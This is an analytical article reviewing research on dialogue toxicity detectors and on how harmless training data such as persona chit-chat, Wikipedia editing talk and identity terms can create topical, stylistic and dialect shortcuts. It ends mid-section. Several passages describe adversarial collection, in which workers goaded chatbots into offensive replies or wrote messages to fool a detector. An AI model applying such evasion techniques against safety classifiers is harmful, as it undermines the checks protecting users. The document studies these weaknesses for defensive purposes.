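So far, the imaginary detector has at least caught nearly all the offensive messages, because none of them looked like chit-chat. If 100 of the 300 did, it would catch one of those and 198 of the others, and recall would fall to 0.66. Precision would drop to just under 3%, slightly lower than if it flagged messages at random.

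Real detectors need not rely on recognising chit-chat alone. The 2019 model that did best on the standard test scored below the imaginary detector's 95, and its score more than halved on the adversarial test. A detector that only recognised chit-chat would have scored about the same on both, unless it classified many of the attacks as chit-chat. Later detectors reached 95 on the standard test, possibly by recognising harm, but that score alone doesn't rule out the shortcut.

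### What gives persona chit-chat away?

The most obvious cue is subject matter. Zhang and colleagues wanted their invented characters to cover "typical topics of human interest", and the published examples include the beach, a father's car dealership, horses, a diet, fantasy video games and model spaceships. Each character appears in about 19 conversations on average, so the same subjects should recur often. A detector could learn that a message about a dog or a job is harmless without learning anything about how people talk when they mean no harm.

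Style is a separate cue from topic, because people can write about dogs in many ways. Persona chit-chat consists largely of short statements about oneself and friendly questions to the other person. Its spelling and punctuation can also be unusual. Hugging Face's *A More Natural PersonaChat*, a tidied version of the data, gives "i really like celine dion . what about you ?" as a typical line from the original, all in lower case with spaces before the punctuation marks. One of the ConvAI2 conversations that Dinan and colleagues print contains the question "aww why did not you play", which seems to come from a program that expands "didn't" into "did not".

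A detector could use quirks like these to identify ConvAI2 lines whatever their topic. Some programs convert all text to lower case and separate the punctuation from the words before classifying it. A detector could not then use the spacing or capitals, but it could still use "did not you".

The third cue is the subjects that people in ConvAI2 rarely discuss. Two strangers playing cheerful characters have little reason to argue about religion, describe an illness or quarrel with each other. Xu and colleagues listed subjects for a chatbot to avoid, including politics, religion, drugs and medical advice, and trained a separate detector to spot them. They adjusted its threshold using ConvAI2 as a sample of conversation that it should mostly not flag. If such subjects rarely appear in the harmless class but do appear in the harmful one, a toxicity detector may treat the subject itself as a sign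 of harm.

This matter is also absent from Blended Skill Talk, a chit-chat dataset designed to combine the conversational skills in ConvAI2 and two related datasets. Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021), in *SaFeRDialogues*, compared it with conversations about safety failures. They had workers read excerpts from the bot-adversarial conversations that ended in an unsafe message, and write a reply objecting to it. Other workers then answered the objection politely. Ung and colleagues ranked the words in each kind of text by frequency, leaving out very common words such as "the":

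| Word | Rank in objections | Rank in chit-chat |
|---|---|---|
| offensive | 12 | 291 |
| rude | 16 | 296 |
| women | 17 | 270 |
| race | 30 | 275 |
| disagree | 44 | 292 |
| violence | 47 | 297 |

No chit-chat rank in the published lists is lower than 297, so "violence" and "rude" are probably among the rarest words in the data. Typical four-word phrases also differ, with "What is your favorite" and "do you like to" in the chit-chat and "racist thing to say" in the objections.

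### Errors in both directions

A detector trained with chit-chat as its harmless class could flag the objections by mistake. Telling a chatbot that its remark about women was offensive is harmless, but the message is about a sensitive subject, disagrees with the other speaker and contains words that rarely appear in small talk. Even the polite answers differ from the chit-chat in word use, since "apologize" ranks 8th in them and 296th in the chit-chat. A detector that flagged such messages would hinder people who were trying to make the conversation more civil.

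A detector can miss harmful text that resembles the harmless class. In a conversation that Ung and colleagues print, a speaker calls labradors "nice companions" and then praises the taste and texture of their meat. Most of the words would fit a chat about pets. Two chatbots were shown this message and a worker's alarmed objection, and both carried on as if the subject were simply dogs. One replied, "Labradors are the best." Chatbots aren't detectors, but a detector that had learned to classify pet talk as harmless would make the same mistake.

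Xu and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone answers a question about hobbies by saying they go to the park to steal things. An unprotected chatbot said this sounded like a lot of fun and asked about pets. A chatbot with a detector trained partly on bot-adversarial conversations changed the subject, so that detector flagged the remark despite the friendly setting.

A model can also pick up a source cue from outside the dialogue. Ung and colleagues trained chatbots on a mixture of chit-chat from Blended Skill Talk and their own conversations about safety failures, which had apologetic replies. Only the chit-chat came with character descriptions, so they suspected that a chatbot would treat a missing description as a sign that it should apologise. They removed the descriptions for their main models but trained one model with them to check. In ordinary conversation, 25% of that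 model's replies contained "sorry", and only 40% of those apologies were appropriate.

However, detectors don't always learn the shortcuts their training data allows. Xu and colleagues collected 131 conversations in which pairs of workers discussed politics, religion, drugs, medical advice or sexual matters, and ran a safety detector on the 1,811 examples drawn from them. The detector's training data included the 2019 sets, so if it strongly tended to flag subjects absent from chit-chat, it should have flagged many of these examples. It flagged only 9.6%, some of which may really have been offensive. This is evidence against a simple topical shortcut in this detector, but weaker evidence against a stylistic one, because the conversations were again between two paid workers chatting online.

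## Did detectors trained on chit-chat learn topic or style?

Detectors trained on chit-chat probably learned topic or style to some extent, but it is unclear how much. Detectors that relied on ConvAI2 for harmless conversation did badly on hostile conversations in 2020, and their scores depend on subject and tone in ways that harm doesn't fully explain. But most of this evidence has other possible explanations, and some of it counts against this conclusion.

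### A test without small talk

The best early test is Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, which Xu and colleagues released in October 2020. It contains 5,784 conversations in which workers tried to goad chatbots into offensive replies. Many workers started by swearing, which existing detectors catch easily, so Xu and colleagues began suggesting open questions about sensitive subjects instead. After that, the workers wrote fewer offensive messages and the chatbots wrote more of them.

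Both classes come from these conversations. A safe turn might be a leading question about religion or a chatbot's attempt to change the subject, so recognising friendly small talk is much less useful here than in the 2019 tests.

Xu and colleagues compared a 2019 detector with several new ones. All of them trained on Wikipedia comments and on the 2019 standard and adversarial sets. The scores are harmful-class F1:

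| Detector | Extra training data | Wikipedia | Standard | Adversarial | Bot-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 detector for conversations | None | 81.2 | 89.0 | 51.4 | 48.3 |
| New, smaller | None | 85.0 | 90.7 | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| New, larger | None | 84.8 | 95.1 | 85.9 | 60.7 |
| New, larger | Automatically labelled Reddit and chit-chat | 83.1 | 94.8 | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| New, larger | Bot-adversarial, last message only | 83.3 | 93.5 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
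| New, larger | Bot-adversarial, with earlier messages | 83.3 | 93.6 | 83.9 | 80.8 |

The drop on the new test is worse than it looks because offensive messages make up 36% of that test and only 10% of the standard and adversarial ones, which makes a high score easier to get. A program that flagged every message would score 53.3 on the new test and 18.2 on the other two. The smaller detector scored 61.0 on the new test, less than eight points above that baseline, and the 2019 detector scored 48.3, which is below it. If the smaller detector had kept its error rates from the standard test, it would have scored about 94 (assuming that its precision and recall there were equal).

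The larger detector, which has more than twice as many parameters as the smaller one, scored four to six points higher on the two tests with ConvAI2 as the harmless class, but no higher on the new test. A source cue would produce this pattern, because a larger model can learn to spot ConvAI2 more reliably without learning more about harm. But the larger model may just have become better at recognising the kind of insult the 2019 workers wrote.

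To get more training data, Xu and colleagues also had their best detector label messages from Reddit and Blended Skill Talk, and trained another detector with these messages added. It gained less than a point on the new test and lost about six on the adversarial one. The detector that supplied the labels would have passed on its own mistakes, including any shortcut, so this result doesn't show that more varied harmless text is useless.

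Training on the new conversations helped far more, and it seems to have reduced both misses and false alarms. In ordinary conversations with people, a chatbot changed the subject in 2.6% of its replies with one of the earlier detectors, and in 0.3% with the detector trained on the new data. In hostile conversations, the share of its replies that people judged safe rose from 87.2% to 94.4%. Lowering the threshold alone would have reduced misses but increased false alarms. However, the chatbot in the ordinary conversations had itself been trained on ConvAI2, so those conversations provide little evidence about false alarms on other kinds of harmless text.

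### Misses and false alarms

A breakdown of errors is available for a related detector, also trained on Wikipedia comments and the two 2019 sets. In 2021 ParlAI gained a set of automatic safety tests for chatbots that used this detector alongside Perspective API and a list of offensive words. To compare the three tools, the testers ran them on 500 messages from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, without the conversations around them. From the published precision and recall, one can work out the counts:

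| Tool | Offensive messages caught (of 217) | Harmless messages flagged (of 283) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| Perspective API | 75 | 16 | 82% |
| Detector trained with chit-chat | 107 | 45 | 70% |

The detector caught more of the offensive messages than any other detector tested, but it missed half of them. It also flagged 16% of the harmless messages, whereas the 2019 detectors had flagged only about 1% to 3% of ConvAI2 lines. At these error rates, if one message in ten had been offensive, as in the 2019 tests, only about 26% of the messages it flagged would have been offensive.

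Both kinds of error could occur if the detectors treated small talk as harmless and other messages as toxic. Harmless messages in a hostile conversation often don't look like small talk, which would explain the false alarms. Most of the chatbots in the collection were trained on ConvAI2 and similar data, so even their offensive replies may have sounded like small talk, and the detectors would have missed some of them.

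In the ParlAI tests, the detector wrongly flagged a chatbot's reply to friendly small talk, in which the chatbot said that it didn't drink much wine and was "more of a whiskey guy". The testers suggested that the detector might have reacted to the mention of alcohol to a stranger who could be under age. If so, it was using the topic as a sign of harm. But this was one of only four replies, out of 180 from that chatbot, that the detector flagged after friendly small talk.

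More strangely, the detector flagged 23 of the 180 replies to friendly small talk from GPT-2, a language model trained on web pages, while Perspective API and the word list flagged none. GPT-2 doesn't naturally write like ConvAI2, so a style shortcut could explain the difference. But Perspective API misses many offensive messages, so some of the 23 replies may have been offensive. In an earlier test by Xu and colleagues, what seems to be the same detector flagged only 2.4% of GPT-2's replies to ConvAI2 conversations. The later testers cut GPT-2's output at a line break to make it look more like dialogue, and details like that may affect the result.

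### Subject and tone

A more systematic test of sensitivity to subject comes from Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, which introduces a dataset called HolisticBias. They inserted 594 descriptions of people, such as "Catholic" and "with two kids", into 26 sentence templates and gave the sentences to a detector trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. The figures below are average offensiveness scores, so they aren't the share of sentences flagged:

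| Template | Average score | Standard deviation across descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm ..." | 2.5% | 8.6 |
| "I have friends who are ..." | 3.6% | 11.9 |
| "What do you think about ...?" | 11.1% | 17.2 |
| "I love ..." | 45.2% | 30.8 |
| "I hate ..." | 99.5% | 1.1 |

The description strongly affected the score, even in friendly sentences. Sentences starting with "I'm" scored at most 0.023% when they described people with two kids, a PhD or long hair, but between 20% and 30% when they described gay people. Sentences starting with "I love" scored at most 2.5% for people with a PhD, about 25% for Asian people and atheists, and about 75% for people with a limb difference. None of these descriptions makes such a sentence offensive. Children and hair are also more typical topics for ConvAI2's invented characters.

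Smith and colleagues included made-up words to see how models handle unfamiliar descriptions. After "I love", the word "fitch" scored about 75%. It has no offensive meaning, so the detector may have reacted to its unfamiliarity. But the templates also add a noun, and a sentence like "I love fitch girls" might sound sexual.

A simple style shortcut doesn't explain these results very well. "I love ..." is a typical way to start a sentence in persona chit-chat, so a detector that accepted anything in that style should have given such sentences low scores. ConvAI2 alone also can't explain the differences between groups, because this detector's harmless class included turns from hostile conversations too. Biases in the comment data, where identity terms often appear in abuse, may have contributed.

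There is better evidence about tone. Xu and colleagues trained chatbots to reply in a chosen style and measured how often the replies triggered a detector trained with ConvAI2. They also asked people to judge replies to hostile conversations:

| Style | Flagged by the detector (Reddit) | Containing a listed word (Reddit) | Judged safe by people (hostile conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chosen style | 16.1% | 4.2% | 62.2% |
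| Calm | 3.8% | 2.0% | 60.0% |
| Hostile | 81.4% | 39.1% | 21.1% |

The calm style cut the detector's flag rate by about three quarters, but people didn't rate the calm replies any safer. This could mean the detector was responding to tone more than content. But the detector and the people rated replies to different conversations. Calmness may actually prevent offence in an ordinary Reddit thread and do nothing when the other person is asking the chatbot to agree with a bigoted remark. Both the detector and the people rated the hostile style much worse.

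Reply length had no consistent effect. DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit comments, normally writes short replies. When Xu and colleagues made it write at least 20 tokens, the share of replies flagged fell from 21.4% to 10.0% on Reddit but rose from 4.4% to 7.9% on ConvAI2. A detector that treated short messages as safe would have flagged the longer replies more often in both cases.

The strongest evidence against a simple topical shortcut is the test on sensitive subjects such as politics and religion, where a detector flagged only 9.6% of the examples. That is about two and a half times the rate for human replies in ConvAI2, although the two figures probably come from different detectors. These results are consistent with a moderate tendency to flag sensitive subjects, but not with a rule that flags everything outside the usual range of small talk.

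### Judging chatbots with a chit-chat detector

Xu and colleagues used ConvAI2 to measure the safety of chatbots, too. They gave each chatbot 2,000 conversations from ConvAI2 and 2,000 from Reddit to continue, then checked the replies with a word list and a ParlAI detector. The detector's safe class was made up partly of ConvAI2 lines, so there is some circularity in this test:

| Source of the replies | ConvAI2, flagged by detector | ConvAI2, containing a listed word | Reddit, flagged by detector | Reddit, containing a listed word |
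|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.9% | 0.3% | 16.5% | 8.8% |
| Chatbot trained on Reddit | 8.1% | 0.4% | 19.3% | 4.9% |
| Same type of chatbot, also trained on ConvAI2 and related data | 1.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 1.7% |

The gap between people on ConvAI2 and people on Reddit is probably real, since the word list shows it too. The chatbots' scores are harder to interpret. Training on ConvAI2 and related data reduced the share of flagged replies to ConvAI2 conversations from 8.1% to 1.8%. But a chatbot that learns to sound like ConvAI2 also sounds more like the detector's harmless training examples, whether or not it becomes safer. In hostile conversations, people judged 55.0% of this chatbot's replies safe, compared with 57.2% for the one trained on Reddit alone. In ordinary Reddit conversations, the share of replies flagged by the word list fell from 4.9% to 1.7%, which suggests that the chatbot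 did improve, though the detector's scores may exaggerate by how much.

Xu and colleagues warned that if a chatbot uses a detector to screen its replies, the same detector will flag almost none of them. They recommended relying on human judgments in such cases.

Researchers continued to use detectors from this line of work as measuring tools. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023) relied mainly on a detector trained on Wikipedia comments, the 2019 data and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, because of doubts that Perspective API's results were reproducible. That detector had a broader harmless class than its predecessors, but any remaining bias towards ConvAI2's style would still have favoured some chatbots over others.

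### Could something else explain the poor results?

The 2019 standard and adversarial sets contain single messages, while Bot-Adversarial Dialogue contains conversations, so missing context may be part of the explanation. But most of the improvement from the new training data didn't require context. The larger detector's score rose from 60.7 to 78.3 with only the last message of each conversation, and including earlier messages added another 2.5 points.

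The format of a whole conversation might also have lowered the older detectors' scores. Xu and colleagues found that the score of a detector trained on single messages from the new data fell from 76.6 to 66.5 when it received four messages at once. But the detector in the ParlAI test received only single messages, and its F1 was still only 58.0, lower than the 60.5 it would have got by flagging all 500 messages.

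Context matters more on other data. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces a dataset of about 11,000 message pairs in which every reply seems safe by itself. For example, "I think so" is fine unless it answers a racist claim. In its tests, existing safety tools such as Perspective API failed badly on this dataset. A detector can therefore fail because it lacks context, even if it hasn't learned to equate chit-chat with harmlessness.

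Harder attacks probably explain much of the remaining gap. Much of the offensive language people wrote to the chatbots was hate speech or other abuse without profanity, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the adversarial nature of the new data mattered most. Some of the chatbots also had a detector screening their replies, so any offensive replies that got through were ones it had already missed. Based on the published rates, these replies make up only about 4% of all the offensive turns, too few to explain why the ParlAI detector missed half of the offensive messages.

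But harder attacks explain missed offensive messages better than they explain false alarms. Subtler offensive messages alone would not explain why a detector flagged 16% of the harmless ones.

The detector's broad definition of "offensive" may also have contributed to the false alarms. Dinan and colleagues had asked what would be OK to say to someone you had just met online, which rules out many things that aren't toxic. In the ParlAI tests, GPT-2 answered an insult with "You have no idea what you are talking about", and only the detector flagged it, which was reasonable under the 2019 definition.

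A broad definition helps explain why the detector flagged more than Perspective API, but it explains less of its disagreement with the labels in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Those labels were broad too, since workers could mark a reply as unsafe even if they thought less than 10% of people would object. Disagreement between people may explain more. Workers who classified the offensive language in these conversations had an agreement of 0.53 on whether a message was offensive at all, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So some of the 45 false alarms may be messages that other people would have called offensive.

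### What the 2019 results say about false alarms

If chit-chat made detectors flag too much, one would expect more false alarms on Wikipedia comments as the amount of chit-chat in training increased. The appendix to the 2019 paper by Dinan and colleagues makes it possible to check:

| Detector | Offensive messages written for the project | ConvAI2 lines in training | Precision on Wikipedia | Recall on Wikipedia |
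|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | None | 0 | 85.3% | 81.5% |
| S1 | Standard | 7,200 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| S2 | Standard | 14,400 | 78.4% | 84.1% |
| S3 | Standard | 21,600 | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| A1 | Adversarial | 7,200 | 78.6% | 84.3% |
| A2 | Adversarial | 14,400 | 73.3% | 85.4% |
| A3 | Adversarial | 21,600 | 71.4% | 86.1% |

S3 and A3 were trained on the same amount and kind of chit-chat, but A3 raised about twice as many false alarms on Wikipedia. The standard detectors' precision also doesn't fall steadily as the amount of chit-chat triples. So chit-chat alone can't explain the over-flagging.

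The difference more likely comes from the adversarial messages, or from how the team tuned the detectors. After training each detector, they adjusted how readily it flagged messages to get the best F1 on validation data. For the adversarial detectors, that data was full of subtle attacks, so flagging more readily raises F1. If A3 had mainly learned to recognise ConvAI2, it should also have flagged fewer ConvAI2 lines than S3, but it flagged three times as many.

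However, Wikipedia comments are a weak test for a chit-chat shortcut, because all seven detectors had trained on plenty of harmless ones and could have learned that they are usually fine. The same detectors might still over-flag harmless text from a source that wasn't in their training data.

On the 2019 conversation data, the best F1 for fastText, a word-averaging model, was only 37.1. If a few characteristic words had distinguished ConvAI2 replies from the offensive ones, even fastText should have separated them. Its low score is therefore also evidence against a simple word-based shortcut, at least in this data.

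But the way the team collected these replies may have removed the cue. Workers had to fool A3, so if it tended to flag anything that didn't sound like ConvAI2, only offensive replies that sounded like ConvAI2 would have entered the dataset. The standard messages didn't have to get past a detector, so word cues could be much stronger in them.

### The missing comparison

A direct test would keep the offensive messages fixed, replace the ConvAI2 lines with the same number of harmless messages from elsewhere, and compare the two detectors on data from a third source. No published experiment seems to have done this with chit-chat. Adding Bot-Adversarial Dialogue to the training data changed both the offensive and harmless classes and brought in messages written by chatbots.

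*On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) reports the closest experiment, which used Wikipedia comments. It kept all the toxic comments and varied only the number of normal ones. With more normal comments in training, the detector labelled more test messages as normal, so it missed more offensive messages but raised fewer false alarms. Because the experiment didn't vary the kind of harmless text, it can't show whether small talk works less well as the harmless class than other text does.

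Class balance may also explain part of the rise from 60.7 to 80.8 on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. About 10% of the examples in the older training sets are offensive, compared with 39% in the new one, and a more even balance would make a detector more likely to flag messages as offensive. The amount of data may have mattered less, since tripling the training set in the Wikipedia experiment while keeping the classes equal in size left the average accuracy unchanged.

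## What happens when the harmless class covers only some subjects?

The Wikipedia experiment on class sizes comes from *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, which Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko published in October 2020. They also asked whether the subjects of the comments affect how well a detector works on another website.

### Talk about editing Wikipedia

They started with about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, of which 15,362 were toxic. To find out what people were discussing, they used a topic model, a program that finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same texts. The model doesn't use the toxicity labels. It represents each topic as a list of words with probabilities, and each comment as a mixture of topics. They tried between 10 and 30 topics and chose 20, because the top words within each topic fitted together best at that number.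 They assigned every comment to its most probable topic, read the top ten words of each topic, and sorted the topics into three groups by hand.

They then ran the same topic model on tweets. The normal tweets came from a collection by Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues, which is mostly a random sample of Twitter.

| Group of topics | Typical top words | Toxic comments | Normal comments | Normal tweets |
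|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (2 topics) | think, want, life | 48% | 24% | 51% |
| Abuse and identity groups (7 topics) | stupid, kill, christian | 34% | 18% | 28% |
| Editing and reference matters (11 topics) | page, edit, link | 18% | 58% | 21% |

Most of the harmless class is therefore about running an encyclopedia, which few people discuss on Twitter. The real share of such tweets is probably below 21%, since the model had to assign every tweet to one of its Wikipedia topics. Given these shares, about 3% of the comments on editing topics are toxic, compared with about 17% of the others, so the subject also predicts the label.

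Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained BERT on all the comments and tested it on the tweets. It correctly classified 96% of the normal tweets. It detected 65% of the hateful tweets on general topics, but only 43% of those on editing topics. For racist tweets, the figures were 37% and 20%. A detector that treated talk about editing as a sign of harmlessness would miss more of the tweets on editing topics in this way. However, only about 450 hateful and 200 racist tweets fell into the editing topics, and they may have been subtler than the rest.

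Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko also ran a more controlled experiment, using one group of topics at a time. They trained each detector on 3,000 toxic comments and either 3,000 or 27,000 normal ones, and repeated every run five times. The detectors trained on general topics and on identity topics did about equally well. The one trained on editing topics caught more of the offensive tweets but wrongly flagged many more normal ones, with either number of normal training comments. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko conclude that it had seen so little harmless text about anything except Wikipedia that it classified unfamiliar subjects as toxic.

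This is the most direct evidence that a narrow harmless class causes false alarms. The result is slightly odd, because the toxic comments in that run also came from the editing topics, so subject shouldn't have separated the classes very well. Presumably an insult that the model assigns to an editing topic is less about editing than a normal comment is.

In the experiment on class sizes, the overall score did not show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Macro F1, the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, was 0.896 with equal classes and 0.899 with all the normal comments.

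### Removing the narrow part

The pair then removed comments on editing topics from the full training data, first only the normal ones and then the toxic ones as well. The table gives the share of tweets that each detector classified correctly. The sexist and racist tweets come from a collection by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy.

| Tweets | Number | Trained on all comments | Without normal comments on editing | Without any comments on editing |
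|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 27,150 | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Hateful | 4,965 | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Sexist | 3,430 | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Racist | 1,976 | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Normal | 53,851 | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Removing the normal comments helped with every kind of tweet, but not by much. The five-point gain on racist tweets is about 100 tweets, and the detector still missed 60% of all the racist tweets and 70% of the sexist ones. The Wikipedia labels cover rude and disrespectful comments in general, so they may be a poor guide to racism and sexism. The gain on normal tweets is one point, and some of that could be rounding.

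Some of the gains on offensive tweets may come from the change in class balance. The removal left about four normal comments for each toxic one, instead of about nine, and in the earlier runs detectors caught more with fewer normal comments. But a change in balance alone should also have increased false alarms, and they fell slightly instead, so that part of the result does seem to be due to subject.

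Macro F1 stayed at 0.89 on held-out Wikipedia comments, which is evidence against the detector relying heavily on topic. Removing the normal comments about editing from the training data left only toxic comments on those topics. A detector that relied on topic would therefore have learned to flag comments about editing, which make up more than half of the normal comments on Wikipedia. Flagging even a tenth of these normal editing comments would have added about 54 false alarms for every 100 toxic comments and visibly lowered macro F1.

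Perhaps BERT could generalize from harmless general conversation to harmless talk about editing, but not the other way round. The division between topics is also imperfect. One of the remaining topics has "editor" and "user" among its top words, so the training data still included some harmless discussion of Wikipedia business.

The 2019 dialogue detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments as well as chit-chat, so they resemble the detector trained on all the comments more than the one restricted to editing topics. Apparently, a harmless class can be mostly about one subject and still work fairly well, as long as the rest is varied. This may be why a later detector trained on the same kinds of data flagged so few messages about politics and religion. A detector with only chit-chat as its harmless class would probably do worse.

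### Football as a sign of abuse

A subject can also become a sign of harm because it dominates the harmful class. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found this in Waseem and Hovy's dataset of tweets. Waseem and Hovy had searched Twitter for terms that often accompany abuse and collected many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, a large number of which were sexist.

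Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in the tweets by their pointwise mutual information with abuse, log [P(word, abuse) / (P(word) × P(abuse))]. This is zero if the word and abuse are unrelated and rises the more they occur together. The top four words were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In Founta's more random sample, nearly all the top ten were swear words or slurs.

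They then trained fastText, the word-averaging model, on Waseem and Hovy's data and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them. The researchers read the tweets and judged at most 5% to be abusive. Even if the detector caught all of those, about 13 in every 14 tweets it flagged were harmless.

These errors occurred because the training data contained almost no harmless tweets about football. Wiegand and colleagues therefore suggest adding randomly chosen tweets that contain words like "football" and "announcer", since hardly any of them would be sexist. They warn that this wouldn't remove the bias completely, because the data contain other misleading words.

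They also estimated how much such words had raised the test scores. Removing 25 words unrelated to abuse lowered macro F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 terms Waseem and Hovy had used to search for tweets instead lowered it to 76.3, so their search method had also left clues to the labels. These drops probably understate the words' effect, since a detector can get similar information from the remaining words.

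### A few prolific authors

In the same collection, one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two others wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A detector could use these three people's writing style and the topics they complain about as shortcuts, instead of learning to recognize harm.

An ordinary test wouldn't reveal this. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) point out in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* that tweets by the same prolific users appear in both the training and test sets. They describe two detectors that had seemed among the best on this data but lost around 30 points of macro F1 on another dataset. Wiegand and colleagues recommend limiting the number of posts per author, which would help.

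Wiegand and colleagues also trained fastText on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. The last column averages their five scores:

| Training data | Collection method | Macro F1 on the same dataset | Average macro F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Mostly random | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta's tweets | Mostly random | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi's mixed sources | Mostly random | 83.3 | 65.6 |
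| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | By subject | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Warner's mixed sources | By subject | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Kumar's Facebook posts | By subject | 70.4 | 62.6 |

Waseem and Hovy's data show the largest drop, 22 points, as expected if subject and authorship had inflated the first score. But the Facebook data, which Kumar's team also collected by subject, show the smallest drop. The datasets define abuse differently too, which lowers cross-dataset scores even for a detector that uses no shortcuts.

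These datasets differ in more than their collection method. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) reports a follow-up experiment that applied both methods to one large body of text. The results broadly agreed with the earlier ones, but the source of the text mattered more than the sampling method. If so, importing a harmless class from another source is riskier than searching one source for particular subjects.

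### Names of groups

Detectors sometimes associate the name of a group with harm. In Warner's data, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In the Facebook data, even common Arabic names such as "Nahid" were strongly correlated with abuse. Few of the harmless examples mention these people, so a detector may flag harmless remarks by or about them. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) gives the example "She makes me happy to be gay", which models trained on biased data classified as abusive. The HolisticBias scores for friendly sentences starting with "I'm" are consistent with this.

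The best-known attempt to fix the problem came from Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective API. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, worked with 127,820 Wikipedia comments. They found "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test data were toxic, and if the same was true in training, Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

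P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The same calculation gives about 0.19 for "muslim" and about 0.10 for "feminist", the latter no higher than for an average comment. A detector that relied only on the word "gay" would be right to predict toxicity, at least on Wikipedia, but it would fail on a website where gay people talk about their lives.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages containing the terms with the most skewed distributions. They took the passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. Human raters confirmed this for 99.5% of a sample of 1,000. For each term, they added enough passages to bring its share of toxic examples down to the average. They did this separately for texts of different lengths because toxic comments tend to be short and the neural network was sensitive to length. Otherwise,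 the network might have learned only that long texts containing "gay" are harmless.

As a control, they trained another detector with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. They tested all the detectors on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting about 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything". To measure bias, they added up the absolute differences between the overall false-alarm rate and the rate for each term t, Σ |FPR − FPR_t|, and did the same for misses. AUC is the same ranking measure as in the DSTC12 competition.

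| | Original data | With random passages | With passages containing the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in false alarms | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Differences in misses | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| AUC on artificial sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

A sum over 50 terms can't exceed 50, so the totals presumably cover all ten trained copies of each detector. In that case, the false-alarm rate for a typical term differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the fix and by 10 or 11 after it. The fix clearly reduced the bias but left most of it in place.

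Adding random harmless passages from the same articles didn't help at all, so the added text had to cover the missing subjects. It didn't have to match the comments in style, since encyclopedia articles helped even though they read quite differently from arguments on talk pages. However, the test sentences are short and formulaic, and the researchers didn't measure the false-alarm rates for these terms in real comments. Someone also has to think of the terms in advance.

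The problem persists in commercial products. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services in 2024 with over five million queries and found that they often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. In the worst case, Google's general moderation service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Amazon's and OpenAI's services did somewhat better than the others.

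Perspective API's false-alarm rate was 3.3% on a set of long online comments and 42.3% on a set of short posts, so the first figure would be a poor guide for someone screening short posts. Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most such services, so it isn't clear how much of this difference comes from their harmless classes. There will be little chance to study Perspective further, because its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

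### Slurs among friends

Group members sometimes reclaim a slur by using it for themselves with affection or pride. On HateCheck, a set of test sentences by Röttger and colleagues, four detectors classified harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs as harmless. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) suggest in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that this is because harmless training text contains plenty of swearing for emphasis, as in "a great fucking idea", but few slurs used in solidarity.

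This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training data of those detectors. *Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) shows how skewed such data can be. In Founta's collection, 82% of the harmful tweets contain a word from a list of slurs and profanity, compared with 8% of the rest.

Sabadin and colleagues also tested whether five open systems could tell harmful texts from harmless ones that resemble them in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system did this less well than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet.

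### Dialect

Dialect can act as a source cue in the same way as a group's name. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) studied African-American English, a variety with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. They trained simple word-based detectors on five Twitter datasets: Founta's, Waseem and Hovy's, a version of Waseem and Hovy's that Waseem had partly relabelled, a harassment dataset by Jennifer Golbeck and others, and a dataset that Davidson had helped to build in 2017.

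For the test they used 1.1 million tweets by people whose language resembled that of mostly black neighbourhoods, and 14.5 million by people whose language resembled that of mostly white ones. The table gives the share of each that the detectors assigned to one of the harmful categories:

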